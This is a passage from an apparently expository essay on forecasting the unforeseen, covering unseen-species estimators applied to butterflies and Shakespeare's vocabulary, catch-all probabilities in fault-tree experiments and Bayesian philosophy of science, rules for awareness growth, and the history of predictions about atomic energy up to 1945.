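Apart from the powers of $r$, the terms on the right are the probabilities of catching the species once, twice and three times on the first trip. Added up over all species, they become the expected numbers of species caught once, twice and three times, and Corbet's table contains the actual numbers. Putting those in gives the estimate

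$$U = r f_1 - r^2 f_2 + r^3 f_3 - \dots$$

The unknown $\lambda$ of each species has dropped out. For another two years $r$ is 1, and

$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + 29 - 22 + 20 - 19 + 20 - 15 + 12 - 14 + 6 - 12 + 6 = 75.$$

By Efron and Thisted's cautious method, the standard error at $r=1$ is the square root of the number of species seen, or about 21 for the 435 species in the table. One more year corresponds to $r=½$, for which the formula gives 45, so Corbet could have expected about that many new species in the first year of a second trip and 30 in the next.

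The formula fails for a return trip of four years. With $r=2$, it gives a weight of 32,768 to each of the six species that Corbet had caught 15 times. The running total is −188,220 after fourteen columns and +8,388 after all fifteen. The powers of $r$ give these species by far the most weight, although they provide almost no information about how many species he had missed.

### How far ahead?

Good and Toulmin knew about this problem and suggested damping the later terms. Orlitsky and colleagues explain why damping helps. Cutting the sum off after a fixed number of terms gives an answer that is too high or too low depending on where the cut falls. If the forecaster averages over many cut-off points, these errors largely cancel. They proved that, with good damping, the worst-case squared error (as a share of the square of $rN$, the most new species there could be) shrinks at least as fast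 as

$$N^{-1/r},$$

up to a constant factor. When $r$ reaches the natural logarithm of $N$, this expression equals $1/e$ however large $N$ is, so collecting more data no longer helps. They also proved that no cleverer method can do much better. Without an assumption about the distribution, the furthest anyone can reliably predict is a sample about $\log N$ times as large as the one they have, up to a constant. The logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2 and the logarithm of a million is 13.8, so a hundred times more data extends the reach by only half.

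Efron and Thisted explain the limit with an example in which Shakespeare knew a million extra words, each so rare that he would use it, on average, once in a million times his known output. We should expect to find one of them in the works we have, so the counts would look almost the same as if he had known none. In a canon a million times as large, about 632,000 of them would appear. The data can't rule out such words, so they put no upper limit on his vocabulary. Efron and Thisted could show only that he probably knew at least 35,000 words that he never used.

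Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, divides the problem into three ranges. In the near future, where the new sample is no larger than the old, he shows that Good and Toulmin's formula is close to the best possible and derives valid margins of error for it. For the intermediate future, up to about $\log N$ times the sample, he offers a new way of weighting the counts that has much better worst-case guarantees. In one simulation, he drew about 1,000 words at random from *Hamlet* and forecast how many new ones the next 5,000 would contain. His 95% intervals contained the true number 95.5% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the best-known older method. On an artificial language of 5,000 equally common words, his intervals contained the true number only 78% of the time.

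To forecast the distant future he has to assume something about the species that nobody has seen. The usual assumption is a power law, under which the number of species more common than $x$ is roughly proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Rare species then follow the same pattern as common ones, and Shakespeare's hidden million words become impossible. If $S$ is the number of species seen so far, the forecast is

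$$S\left((1+r)^{\alpha} - 1\right),$$

and Eriksson estimates $\alpha$ as $f_1/S$, the share of known species seen only once. (Corbet had already noticed that this share seemed to stay constant over time.) With 10,000 observations and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, and ignoring constants, the horizon moves from about 9 times the sample to about 22,000 times.

Shakespeare's word counts show roughly how much the assumption matters. The last row applies Eriksson's power-law formula to the counts, and the other rows are Efron and Thisted's figures.

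| Method | New words in as much text again | New words in ten times as much text |
|---|---|---|
| Good and Toulmin's sum | 11,430 | no usable answer |
| The same sum, damped | 11,441 | 45,188 |
| Fisher's model | 11,483 | 57,704 |
| Power law | about 11,700 | about 62,600 |

The methods agree to within 3% over the shorter range but differ by more than a third over the longer one. Fisher's model fits the known counts almost perfectly, but it also implies that Shakespeare's vocabulary was infinite, so a model's good fit to past data is weak evidence here that its predictions are accurate.

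In practice, the power law seems to have less of an advantage at long range than theory suggests. Eriksson compared the methods on *Hamlet*, butterfly records, fragments of a genome, packs of trading cards and messages on a social network. Neither family of methods was consistently better, and the power law did not do better at long range. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, found that the best extrapolating methods were accurate for samples up to ten times as large as the original. Simple estimates of the *total* number of species tended to be too low when many species were rare and the sample covered only 1% to 5% of the population.

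### A new poem by Shakespeare?

In 1985 the scholar Gary Taylor announced that he had found an unknown poem by Shakespeare, "Shall I Die?", which let Efron and Thisted test a forecast. *Shakespear's New Poem* (2021) sets out their figures. If 1.6% of the words were expected to be new, a 429-word poem by Shakespeare should contain about seven words that appear nowhere else in his works. The poem contained nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

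The count of new words doesn't reliably distinguish Shakespeare from other poets. The Claremont Shakespeare Clinic, a project on the authorship question, nevertheless recalls the announcement as showing that he could have written "Shall I Die?" and that Donne, Marlowe and Jonson could not have written comparable poems. Efron and Thisted ran the new-word test on poems of known authorship, adjusting for how many rare words each contained overall. Jonson's poem had 8 new words where they expected 7, and Marlowe's had 10, as expected. Two of the four Shakespeare poems were far from the prediction, with 1 new word where they expected 4 and 14 where they expected 8. A more elaborate test, of how the rare words were divided between the very rare and the less rare, did separate the other poets from Shakespeare, and "Shall I Die?" passed it.

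Scholars have since almost universally rejected the attribution. If they are right, the forecast of seven came close for a poem that Shakespeare didn't write, which makes it poor evidence for the method. Efron and Thisted had warned in 1976 that the old sample has to be typical of the new one, and that their estimates would not hold for a find made up entirely of business letters. Even a poem may have differed too much from the old sample, since later tests of the same kind found Shakespeare's plays consistent with one another but not with his poems.

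### When one novelty leads to another

Corbet's butterflies were all in Malaya before he arrived, and catching one did not create others. Inventions seem different, because nobody could have thought of a web browser before there were computer networks. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the things that are one step away from what already exists, and each such step makes new things possible.

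Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, built this idea into an urn. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back with $\rho$ more of the same colour. If the colour has never come up before, she also adds $\nu+1$ balls of brand-new colours. When $\nu$ is smaller than $\rho$, the number of different colours seen after $N$ draws grows in the long run in proportion to

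$$N^{\nu/\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 4$ and $\nu = 2$, for example, it takes four times as many draws to see twice as many colours. When $\nu$ is larger than $\rho$, new colours keep appearing at a steady rate. In De Morgan's urn, by contrast, drawing a new colour does not make another new one more likely, and *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) points out that the number of colours therefore grows only logarithmically. If the urn starts with no colours, a thousand draws would produce about 7 and a million only about 14.

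Tria and colleagues compared their urn with records of words in texts, songs played online, edits to Wikipedia, and tags on photographs and web pages. In all four, the number of different items grew roughly as a power of the length of the record, as it does in their urn. This is weaker evidence for the adjacent possible than it looks, because one version of the urn is mathematically the same as a standard process in which the order of the draws carries no information, according to *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025). By Kingman's theorem, such a process looks exactly like sampling from a fixed population with a long tail of rare kinds, so an observer who saw only the draws could not tell whether the urn had been growing.

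The order of events is better evidence. *Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021) notes that order generally matters in the growing urn. Tria and colleagues found that related items, such as songs by the same writer, were more tightly bunched in their data than in randomly shuffled copies of it. Their basic urn did not reproduce this bunching until they added a rule that makes related colours more likely to follow one another. The bunching is consistent with one novelty leading to another, but a listener working through an old album would also produce it, even though all the songs were already available. Tria and colleagues accept that they can observe only what people did, not the possibilities that each step opened up.

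### Treating history as an urn

The amount of novelty can be predictable even when the space of possibilities is growing. If $\nu$ and $\rho$ stay the same, a forecaster can extrapolate the number of new colours in Tria and colleagues' urn about as well as Corbet could extrapolate the number of new butterfly species. The forecasts fail if $\nu$ or $\rho$ changes, for instance because a new instrument opens up a whole field at once. The trend would then break with no more warning than there was for British productivity in 2008. Eriksson gives an extreme example of discoveries that arrive together. If all the animals in a region live in one cave, an expedition finds either none of them or all of them, so counting what earlier expeditions found is no help.

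His social-network messages are a milder, real-life case. The forecasting methods gave completely different results on the messages in their true order than on shuffled copies, which suggests that the earlier part of the record was not typical of the later part. Eriksson recommends a check for any dated list of events. The forecaster treats the first part of the list as the first expedition, forecasts how many new kinds will appear in the second part, and compares the forecast with the actual number.

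The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. Suppose a newspaper sorts its last 500 front-page stories into types and finds 40 types with only one story each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next front-page story will be of a new type is 40/500, or 8%. If the editors had sorted more finely, treating an earthquake in Peru and an earthquake in Japan as different types, nearly every story would have been the only one of its type and the estimate would have been close to 100%. Efron and Thisted, who estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but didn't use, could tell words apart by their spelling. Historians have no such rule for events, and philosophers who want to reserve some probability for hypotheses nobody has thought of don't even have a sample to count.

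The 8% estimate is still more informative than the zero the paper would get by assuming its list of types was complete. But it covers new types of story of every size, from a novel kind of tax fraud to the first atomic bomb, and the counts can't be used to tell them apart.

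## A car that will not start: the probability of "something else"

A forecaster who has no past cases to count, such as the newspaper's old stories, has to judge how much probability to leave for the *catch-all*, the "something else" entry at the end of a list that covers everything the list leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how well people do this by showing them lists with several important entries removed.

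The lists took the form of a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how a system can fail. The failure goes at one end and the possible causes branch off from it, with more specific causes under each. This tree was for a car that fails to start, delaying a trip by at least a minute. It had six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw the whole tree, and others saw one of two pruned versions, each missing three of the six main branches. The researchers told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities, and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 such delays each branch would cause.

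If people allow for what is missing, whatever the first group gave to the missing branches should turn up under "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report the averages, along with those for professional mechanics who saw either the full tree or the first pruned one:

| Share of starting failures (%) | Students, full tree | Students, first pruned tree | Students, second pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, first pruned tree |
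|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | missing | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | missing | 35.7 | 10.8 | missing |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | missing | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | missing | 34.3 | 24.8 | missing |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | missing | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | missing | 7.3 | 2.5 | missing |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
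| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8 | 61.1 | | 44.1 |

Students who saw the branches missing from the first pruned tree gave them a total of 39 percentage points, but students who saw the pruned tree gave "all other problems" only 6 extra points. For the second pruned tree, the missing branches totaled 53 points, and "all other problems" gained 15. In both cases, students who saw the pruned tree gave the rest to the branches it still showed.

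The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, yet Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability to the right place, against 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. But there were only 29 mechanics in all, and they still left more than half of the missing probability in the wrong place.

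Even the percentage points that did move to "all other problems" may not show that anyone noticed the list was incomplete. If people begin by giving every entry an equal share and then adjust, "all other problems" starts at 14% on a list of seven and at 25% on a list of four. A shorter list could therefore raise its share by several points without anyone thinking about ignition systems.

A second study found the same pattern, and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures of all kinds were less likely. This is worrying because engineers use fault trees to judge the safety of nuclear reactors, and an engineer who overlooks a cause may make the whole system look safer to the people who read the analysis. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches.

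Later researchers agreed that people leave too little for the catch-all but disagreed about why. One explanation is that people don't think of causes the tree doesn't show. In 1988 the psychologists Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued that people also interpret the remaining categories more broadly. A driver who sees no ignition branch may count a bad ignition cable as a battery problem, in which case some of the extra probability given to the battery is not a mistake. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested both explanations against a third, that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Knowing the subject seems to help somewhat. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about it were more accurate but still left too little for the missing causes.

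### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description $A$ has some support $s(A)$, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that $A$ rather than $B$ is true is

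$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

If someone unpacks $A$ into two separate parts, $A_1$ and $A_2$, the support usually grows:

$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2).$$

Suppose the branches a driver can see have a total support of 5, and the phrase "all other problems" has a support of 1. The judged probability of "all other problems" is then 1/6, or 17%. Now suppose someone divides that phrase into a faulty starter motor (1.5), a faulty ignition (1.5), mischief (0.5) and anything else (0.5). The driver has learned nothing new about cars, but the support for these problems rises to 4 and their combined judged probability to 4/9, or 44%.

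It would be convenient if unpacking always brought people closer to the truth. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students judged the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, judging by the death statistics that Slovic and colleagues used, so unpacking helped. For unnatural causes the answers rose from 32% to 53%, when the truth was about 8%. Unpacking raises the judged probability whether it was too low or too high to begin with. (This is also a reason for caution about detailed scenarios, which can seem more probable than they are.)

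*Support Theory* reports that the effect is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The car experiment asked about frequencies, delays out of every 100, and people still made large errors. The theory's formula also requires $P(A, B)$ and $P(B, A)$ to add up to 1, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues, 2001) reports experiments in which the totals were sometimes above 1 and sometimes below it.

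### Imagining that the plan has failed

To unpack "something else", people need some idea of what it might contain. A popular way to get ideas is the *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before a project starts, its members imagine that it has already failed and write down the reasons. The method makes use of hindsight bias. Because the causes of a known outcome tend to seem obvious, pretending that the project has failed may bring the causes to mind in time to act on them.

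Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He credited this to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, and management writers have repeated the figure ever since. The study doesn't support his claim. Mitchell and her colleagues gave people imaginary events to explain, then counted and classified their reasons. Nobody could have marked those reasons as correct, because the events never took place. At most, the 30% could describe how many more reasons people gave.

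Earlier work had suggested that people explain past events more fully than future ones. But past events are certain and future ones usually aren't, so Mitchell and her colleagues varied time and certainty separately. People gave more reasons, and more of them were specific incidents, when they took the outcome as settled. Whether the event lay in the past or the future mattered little. If that is right, asking people why a project will definitely fail should work about as well as asking them to pretend to look back on its failure.

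In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others criticized the plan in more ordinary ways, such as listing pros and cons. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. That is useful if they were overconfident, as planners often are, but a method that made people gloomy about every plan would also lower their confidence. A better test would be to use premortems and ordinary criticism to list reasons why a large number of real projects might fail, and later check which lists contained more of the things that went wrong.

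### The catch-all in science

A mechanic who sees a fault tree with branches removed has met ignition faults before and only needs a reminder, but no reminder could have helped a physicist in 1900 think of general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The philosophical problem is how she could have allowed for a theory that did not yet exist.

Suppose she uses the Bayesian method. Let $T$ be the only theory anyone has proposed, let $C$ be the catch-all "some other theory is true", and let $E$ be a new piece of evidence. Bayes' theorem gives

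$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E \mid T)\,P(T) + P(E \mid C)\,P(C)}.$$

The catch-all, $C$, appears in two terms. $P(C)$ is the probability, before seeing the evidence, that the truth was something nobody had thought of. $P(E \mid C)$ is the probability of the evidence if that were so, and it is very hard to see how anyone could know this.

The orbit of Mercury shows the difficulty. By 1859 astronomers knew that it shifted slightly faster than Newton's laws implied, and many suspected the pull of an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, or of other unseen matter near the sun. Suppose that our physicist gives Newton's theory plus hidden matter a probability of 0.9 and the catch-all 0.1. Astronomers then search for the hidden matter and find nothing, which she had given a probability of 0.2 if the matter was there. If she thinks this result equally likely under an unknown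 theory, the catch-all stays at 0.1. If she puts that likelihood at 0.5, the catch-all rises to 0.22, and if she puts it at 1, to 0.36. She has no good way to choose the likelihood, because she doesn't know what the unknown theory would imply about the space near the sun.

In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony suggested giving every seriously proposed theory a high enough starting probability that evidence could establish it, and reserving some probability for a catch-all, which covers theories not on the list. Each new theory takes its probability from the catch-all. John Earman pointed out in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that the catch-all would therefore shrink. If it begins at 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the fifth starts at about 0.003, only because it came fifth. Earman also thought that a revolutionary theory makes scientists reconsider the old ones.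 They then have to choose new starting probabilities by arguing about what is plausible, a step Bayes' theorem does not cover.

Another philosopher, Wesley Salmon, suggested avoiding the catch-all by comparing theories only with one another. In the ratio of $P(T_1 \mid E)$ to $P(T_2 \mid E)$, the denominators of Bayes' theorem cancel, and both troublesome numbers disappear. The physicist can then say that one theory is ten times as probable as another, but not whether either is probable, which someone relying on one of them would want to know.

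Some philosophers doubt that a catch-all makes sense. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that "none of the above" has a definite meaning only against a full set of possibilities, and a person who can't describe some of the possibilities doesn't seem to have the full set in mind. They admit that this objection may go too far, since people have beliefs about many things they can't describe precisely. They conclude that rationality permits a catch-all but does not require one. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends both the catch-all and the ordinary Bayesian method. She argues that becoming aware of something new means learning to tell apart possibilities that one had lumped together. On this view, general relativity was in the physicist's "something else" all along, and in 1915 the physicist became able to pick it out.

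Modeling the physicist as having given general relativity a probability of zero would misdescribe her, as Schipper (2025) explains in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*. Someone who gives a theory zero probability is certain that it is false and should be willing to bet everything she owns against it, but a person who has never heard of the theory has no view on it or on its denial.

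### How often was the answer something nobody had thought of?

None of these proposals settles what probability the catch-all should have. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which people base that probability on how often they have overlooked things before. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford applies much the same reasoning to the whole of science with his argument from *unconceived alternatives*.

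Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory was among the candidates. Stanford argues that it often was not. Scientists repeatedly accepted the best theory they had without thinking of another that fitted their evidence about as well and that later scientists accepted. His main cases are from 19th-century research on heredity. Charles Darwin thought that particles from all over a parent's body collected in its reproductive cells and built the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never really considered that parent and child might be alike because both had grown from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too, at least to their theories about things that nobody can observe directly.

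The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach has a good reply, which is that the famous failures come from a small and early part of the scientific record. Scientific output has grown exponentially. If it doubles every 20 years, seven eighths of all the scientific work ever done belongs to the last 60 years, and Fahrbach argues that scientists have overturned very few of their best theories in that time. The strength of his reply depends on whether the amount of research is a good measure of how thoroughly scientists have looked for alternatives. Stanford thinks it isn't, because peer review and competition for grants now discourage people from pursuing radically different ideas.

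A forecaster can use Stanford's history as a rough base rate for the catch-all. It is a poor one because historians of science write more about upheavals than about theories that lasted, and because theories of heredity may be a bad guide to next year's oil price. It is still better supported than De Morgan's reserve of one extra ball, which had no evidence behind it.

### Making room for a newcomer

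Eventually somebody thinks of the missing possibility, and people who had divided all their probability among the old ones have to shift some of it to the new one. Philosophers and economists call this change *awareness growth*. It differs from ordinary learning, in which a person finds out more about possibilities already on the list.

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for it. One of their examples is syphilis. They suppose that Europeans before Columbus knew that sex could spread disease, but had no idea of this particular disease until it arrived from the New World. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the odds between the old possibilities stay the same when a new one appears. If $p$ is an old possibility's probability and the newcomer gets $\delta$, the revised probability is

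$$p_{\text{new}} = (1 - \delta)\,p.$$

Suppose a shopkeeper thinks a late delivery was caused by either traffic (0.6) or a breakdown (0.4). Then she realizes that the driver may have gone to her old address, and she gives that a probability of 0.1. Traffic falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and a breakdown to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so traffic is still 1.5 times as probable as a breakdown. If she later learns that the driver has the new address, she returns to 0.6 and 0.4 by Bayes' theorem, which is why Karni and Vierø call the rule *reverse Bayesianism*.

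She chose the 0.1 herself. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) emphasize that the rule fixes the odds among the old possibilities but leaves the probability of the new one open. They also assume that the outcomes of different actions are independent, which is reasonable for, say, drilling for gas in one place and importing it in another. Someone who knows how likely a newly discovered outcome is can then work out the rest of the revised probabilities, but she still has to get that first number from somewhere else. Karni and Vierø (2016) went on to model people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, and who let this expectation affect their choices.

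Keeping the old odds seems sensible for the late delivery, but not always. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then another friend points out that your birthday is coming up and that they may be planning a surprise party. This new possibility takes a little probability from each of the old ones, but it also explains away the suspicious evidence, so an affair becomes much less probable *compared with* their simply being good friends.

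Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, has a pair of examples that go deeper. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat, and you hear singing from the shower. You give the landlord 0.5 and Bob 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there could be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You give heads 0.5 and tails 0.5, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you find out that some of these coins have Stonehenge there instead. If the newcomer gets 0.2 each time, sensible people would presumably revise like this:

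| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant | not considered | 0.2 |
| | | |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tails with Stonehenge | not considered | 0.2 |

In the flat, the odds between the landlord and Bob stay the same, and the odds between the landlord and "a tenant" change. With the coin, the odds between heads and tails stay the same, and the odds between heads and "a lion" change. The two situations began with the same probabilities, so no rule that uses only the old probabilities can get both right.

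Reverse Bayesianism fails in both cases if it is applied to every old possibility. In the flat, "Bob" and "a tenant" started out equally probable, and they can stay equal only if the other tenant has probability zero. Steele and Stefánsson had suggested a narrower rule, which keeps the old odds only where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. Mahtani shows that this rule works for the flat, but that with the coin it would lower the probability of heads to 0.4 and raise that of tails to 0.6, even though the coin is fair and the new possibility is only a different picture on it.

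Mahtani argues that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. Discovering another tenant would hardly surprise you on your first visit to what looks like a shared house, but it would astonish you if you had stayed there a dozen times. You had not thought of another tenant in either case, so the difference must come from something in your mind besides your stated probabilities. This seems right for tenants and coins, but Mahtani leaves aside cases that involve radically new concepts, which include general relativity in 1900.

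Supporters of the rule can reply that "the coin lands tails" becomes a different proposition once you know about Stonehenge, so its old probability no longer applies. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc, and Mahtani points out that if every discovery changes all the propositions, there are none left for the rule to apply to. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, splits the change in awareness into two stages. A person first works out what the new set of possibilities is and how the old ones fit into it, and only then extends her probabilities to the new set. He argues that Mahtani's cases are about the first stage and that reverse Bayesianism is a proposal about the second. This saves the rule but moves much of the difficulty to the first stage.

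Schipper's 2025 reply allows for people who doubt their own probabilities. Suppose someone is 90% confident that two outcomes are equally likely, and 10% confident that the first is twice as likely as the second. She acts on the view she thinks most probable, so she treats the outcomes as equally likely. Then she becomes aware of a new consideration. Suppose the equal-odds view can be extended to include it in ten ways, each getting 9% of her confidence, while the two-to-one view can be extended in only one way, which gets 10%. The two-to-one view is now the most probable single view, so she switches to it, even though she followed reverse Bayesianism in dividing up her confidence. This happens because she acts on a single view; averaging over all of them would have kept the old odds. Schipper offers the model as a generalization of reverse Bayesianism for discoveries that make people doubt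 their earlier judgement, and he still expects the original rule to be useful in economics.

Chakravarty and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and others with results consistent with the rule. This is a little evidence about how people actually behave, but the philosophers' counterexamples are about whether the rule is a good one.

### Potential surprise

All these difficulties arise because probabilities must add up to 1, so a newly added possibility can gain probability only if others lose it. The English economist George Shackle wanted to drop that requirement. In *Expectation in Economics* (1949) and later books, he treated business decisions as one-offs, much as Knight had, and argued that nobody making such a decision can list all its possible outcomes.

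Shackle proposed measuring how surprised a person would be if something happened. *Potential surprise* runs from zero, for something that seems perfectly possible, up to a maximum for something that seems impossible. If we put the maximum at 1 and write $y(A)$ for the potential surprise of $A$, the main rule is

$$y(A \text{ or } B) = \min\big(y(A),\, y(B)\big).$$

Hearing that one of two things has happened is only as surprising as the less surprising of the two. At least one entry on a complete list of possibilities must have zero surprise, because something has to happen. Several entries can have zero, and the numbers don't have to add up to a fixed total.

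This makes it easy to add new causes. Suppose the shopkeeper gives traffic a surprise of 0 and a breakdown 0.2. When she thinks of the old address, she can give it 0.3 and leave the other two unchanged. She can also give "something else" a surprise of 0 from the start, meaning that an unlisted cause would not surprise her, without having to invent a share of the probability for it.

But in Shackle's system, small chances never add up to a large one. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, one of which is certain to win. "One of the tickets wins" must have zero surprise, so by the rule above at least one ticket must have zero surprise, and since the tickets are all alike, they all must. A woman with one ticket should therefore not be at all surprised to win. A man who holds all the other tickets should not be at all surprised to win or to lose. Winning has the same potential surprise for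 both of them, though he is far more likely to win. This is a serious defect for insurers and anyone else facing many small dangers at once.

Potential surprise is also hard to grade. Forecasters who report it are wrong only when something happens that they had called surprising, so they can keep a perfect record by calling nothing surprising. Someone who assigns zero surprise to both rain and a dry day is never wrong, while a probability forecast of 50% receives a penalty of one bit under the logarithmic rule whether or not it rains.

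## Atomic energy, 1903 to 1945: whether new knowledge can be predicted

No physicist in 1900 could have named general relativity, but within a few years physicists could read about atomic weapons. Several scientists and a novelist described atomic energy decades before anyone released it on a large scale. Their dated lectures, books and patents show in some detail which parts of a discovery people can anticipate.

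### From radium to the bomb

In Montreal in 1902, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy proposed that radioactive atoms turn into atoms of other elements. By 1903 they had established that the energy stored in atoms was more than a million times that of any source previously known on earth, according to *The Central Role of Energy*, a study of Soddy's work. In 1904 Soddy told British military engineers that anyone who learned to control the release of this energy would have a weapon that could destroy the earth.

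H. G. Wells read Soddy's popular book on radium and drew on it for his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. In the novel, a scientist learns to set off radioactivity at will in 1933, and in the 1950s the great powers destroy one another's cities with "atomic bombs". Airmen drop the bombs by hand, and the bombs keep erupting for weeks instead of exploding all at once. Physicists knew of the idea, and later in 1914 Rutherford discussed Wells's bombs with a New Zealand reporter, whose interview appeared in the Herald's *Radio Activity*.

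On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from "transformation of these atoms is talking moonshine", according to *The Times*, as quoted by Today in Science History. The remark was fair given the experiments so far. The year before, his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton carried, but only about one proton in a billion split an atom, so the beam used millions of times more energy than the splits released.

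Historians disagree about how much Rutherford meant to rule out. In the *Times* version, he also said he hoped to learn more about atoms in the next few years. The cabled summary in the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933) was blunter, saying that experiments proved the hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine. John Jenkin, in a paper on what Rutherford really meant, argues that he took the possibility seriously in private and had told a senior defence official, Maurice Hankey, that work on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise reports that Rutherford feared people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous forecast is a poor guide to what he believed.

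Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, was in London when he read about the speech. By his later account it annoyed him, and that autumn, while crossing a street, he thought of a way round the problem. The neutron, discovered by James Chadwick in 1932, has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it as it repels a proton. If some element gave out two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would sustain itself.

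Let $k$ be the average number of neutrons from one splitting that go on to cause another. After $n$ rounds, one neutron has become

$$k^n.$$

A chain reaction depends on $k$, the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. If $k$ is 0.99, one neutron leads to about 100 splittings before the process dies out. If $k$ is 2, about 80 rounds would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium, in around a millionth of a second. A bomb is therefore possible only if $k$ is above 1, and Rutherford's figures for proton beams contained no information about $k$.

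Szilard had a mechanism but did not know of an element that would make it work. He applied for a patent in 1934, noting that a large enough mass would explode, and tried to have the patent kept secret. The War Office saw no need, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936. He hoped that beryllium, and later indium, would work, but neither did. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer any point in maintaining the patent.

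That same week, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin were writing up a strange result. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an atom little more than half as heavy. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission. In January 1939 Szilard cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter. Enrico Fermi had almost certainly split uranium in Rome in 1934 without realizing it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone took her seriously.

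Szilard also recalled that in early 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Within weeks, experiments in Paris and New York showed that fission releases extra neutrons.

Most physicists still thought that a bomb would need tons of uranium, too much for an aircraft to carry. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, considered a bomb made from separated uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. They calculated that about 600 grams would sustain an explosive chain reaction, and that a five-kilogram bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite. The true minimum for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, still small enough for a bomb. In their memorandum to the British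 government, they also warned of radioactive fallout and said that the most effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat to use one in return. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

### What had people imagined?

By 1914 Soddy and Wells had described the amount of energy in atoms, its use in engines and weapons, and a future war that destroyed cities. In that sense, they had imagined the bomb. Wells's date of 1933 was a lucky guess, though, and one success is weak evidence of how well science fiction writers predict overall.

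From 1933 to early 1939 the bomb was an underrated event for most nuclear physicists, who knew of the idea and thought it very unlikely to work. They may have been reasonable given what they knew, because whether a bomb would work depended on facts about uranium that nobody had measured. Each fission of uranium-235 releases about 2.5 neutrons on average. If the figure were 0.8, there would have been no bomb, even though Szilard's idea would have been just as clever.

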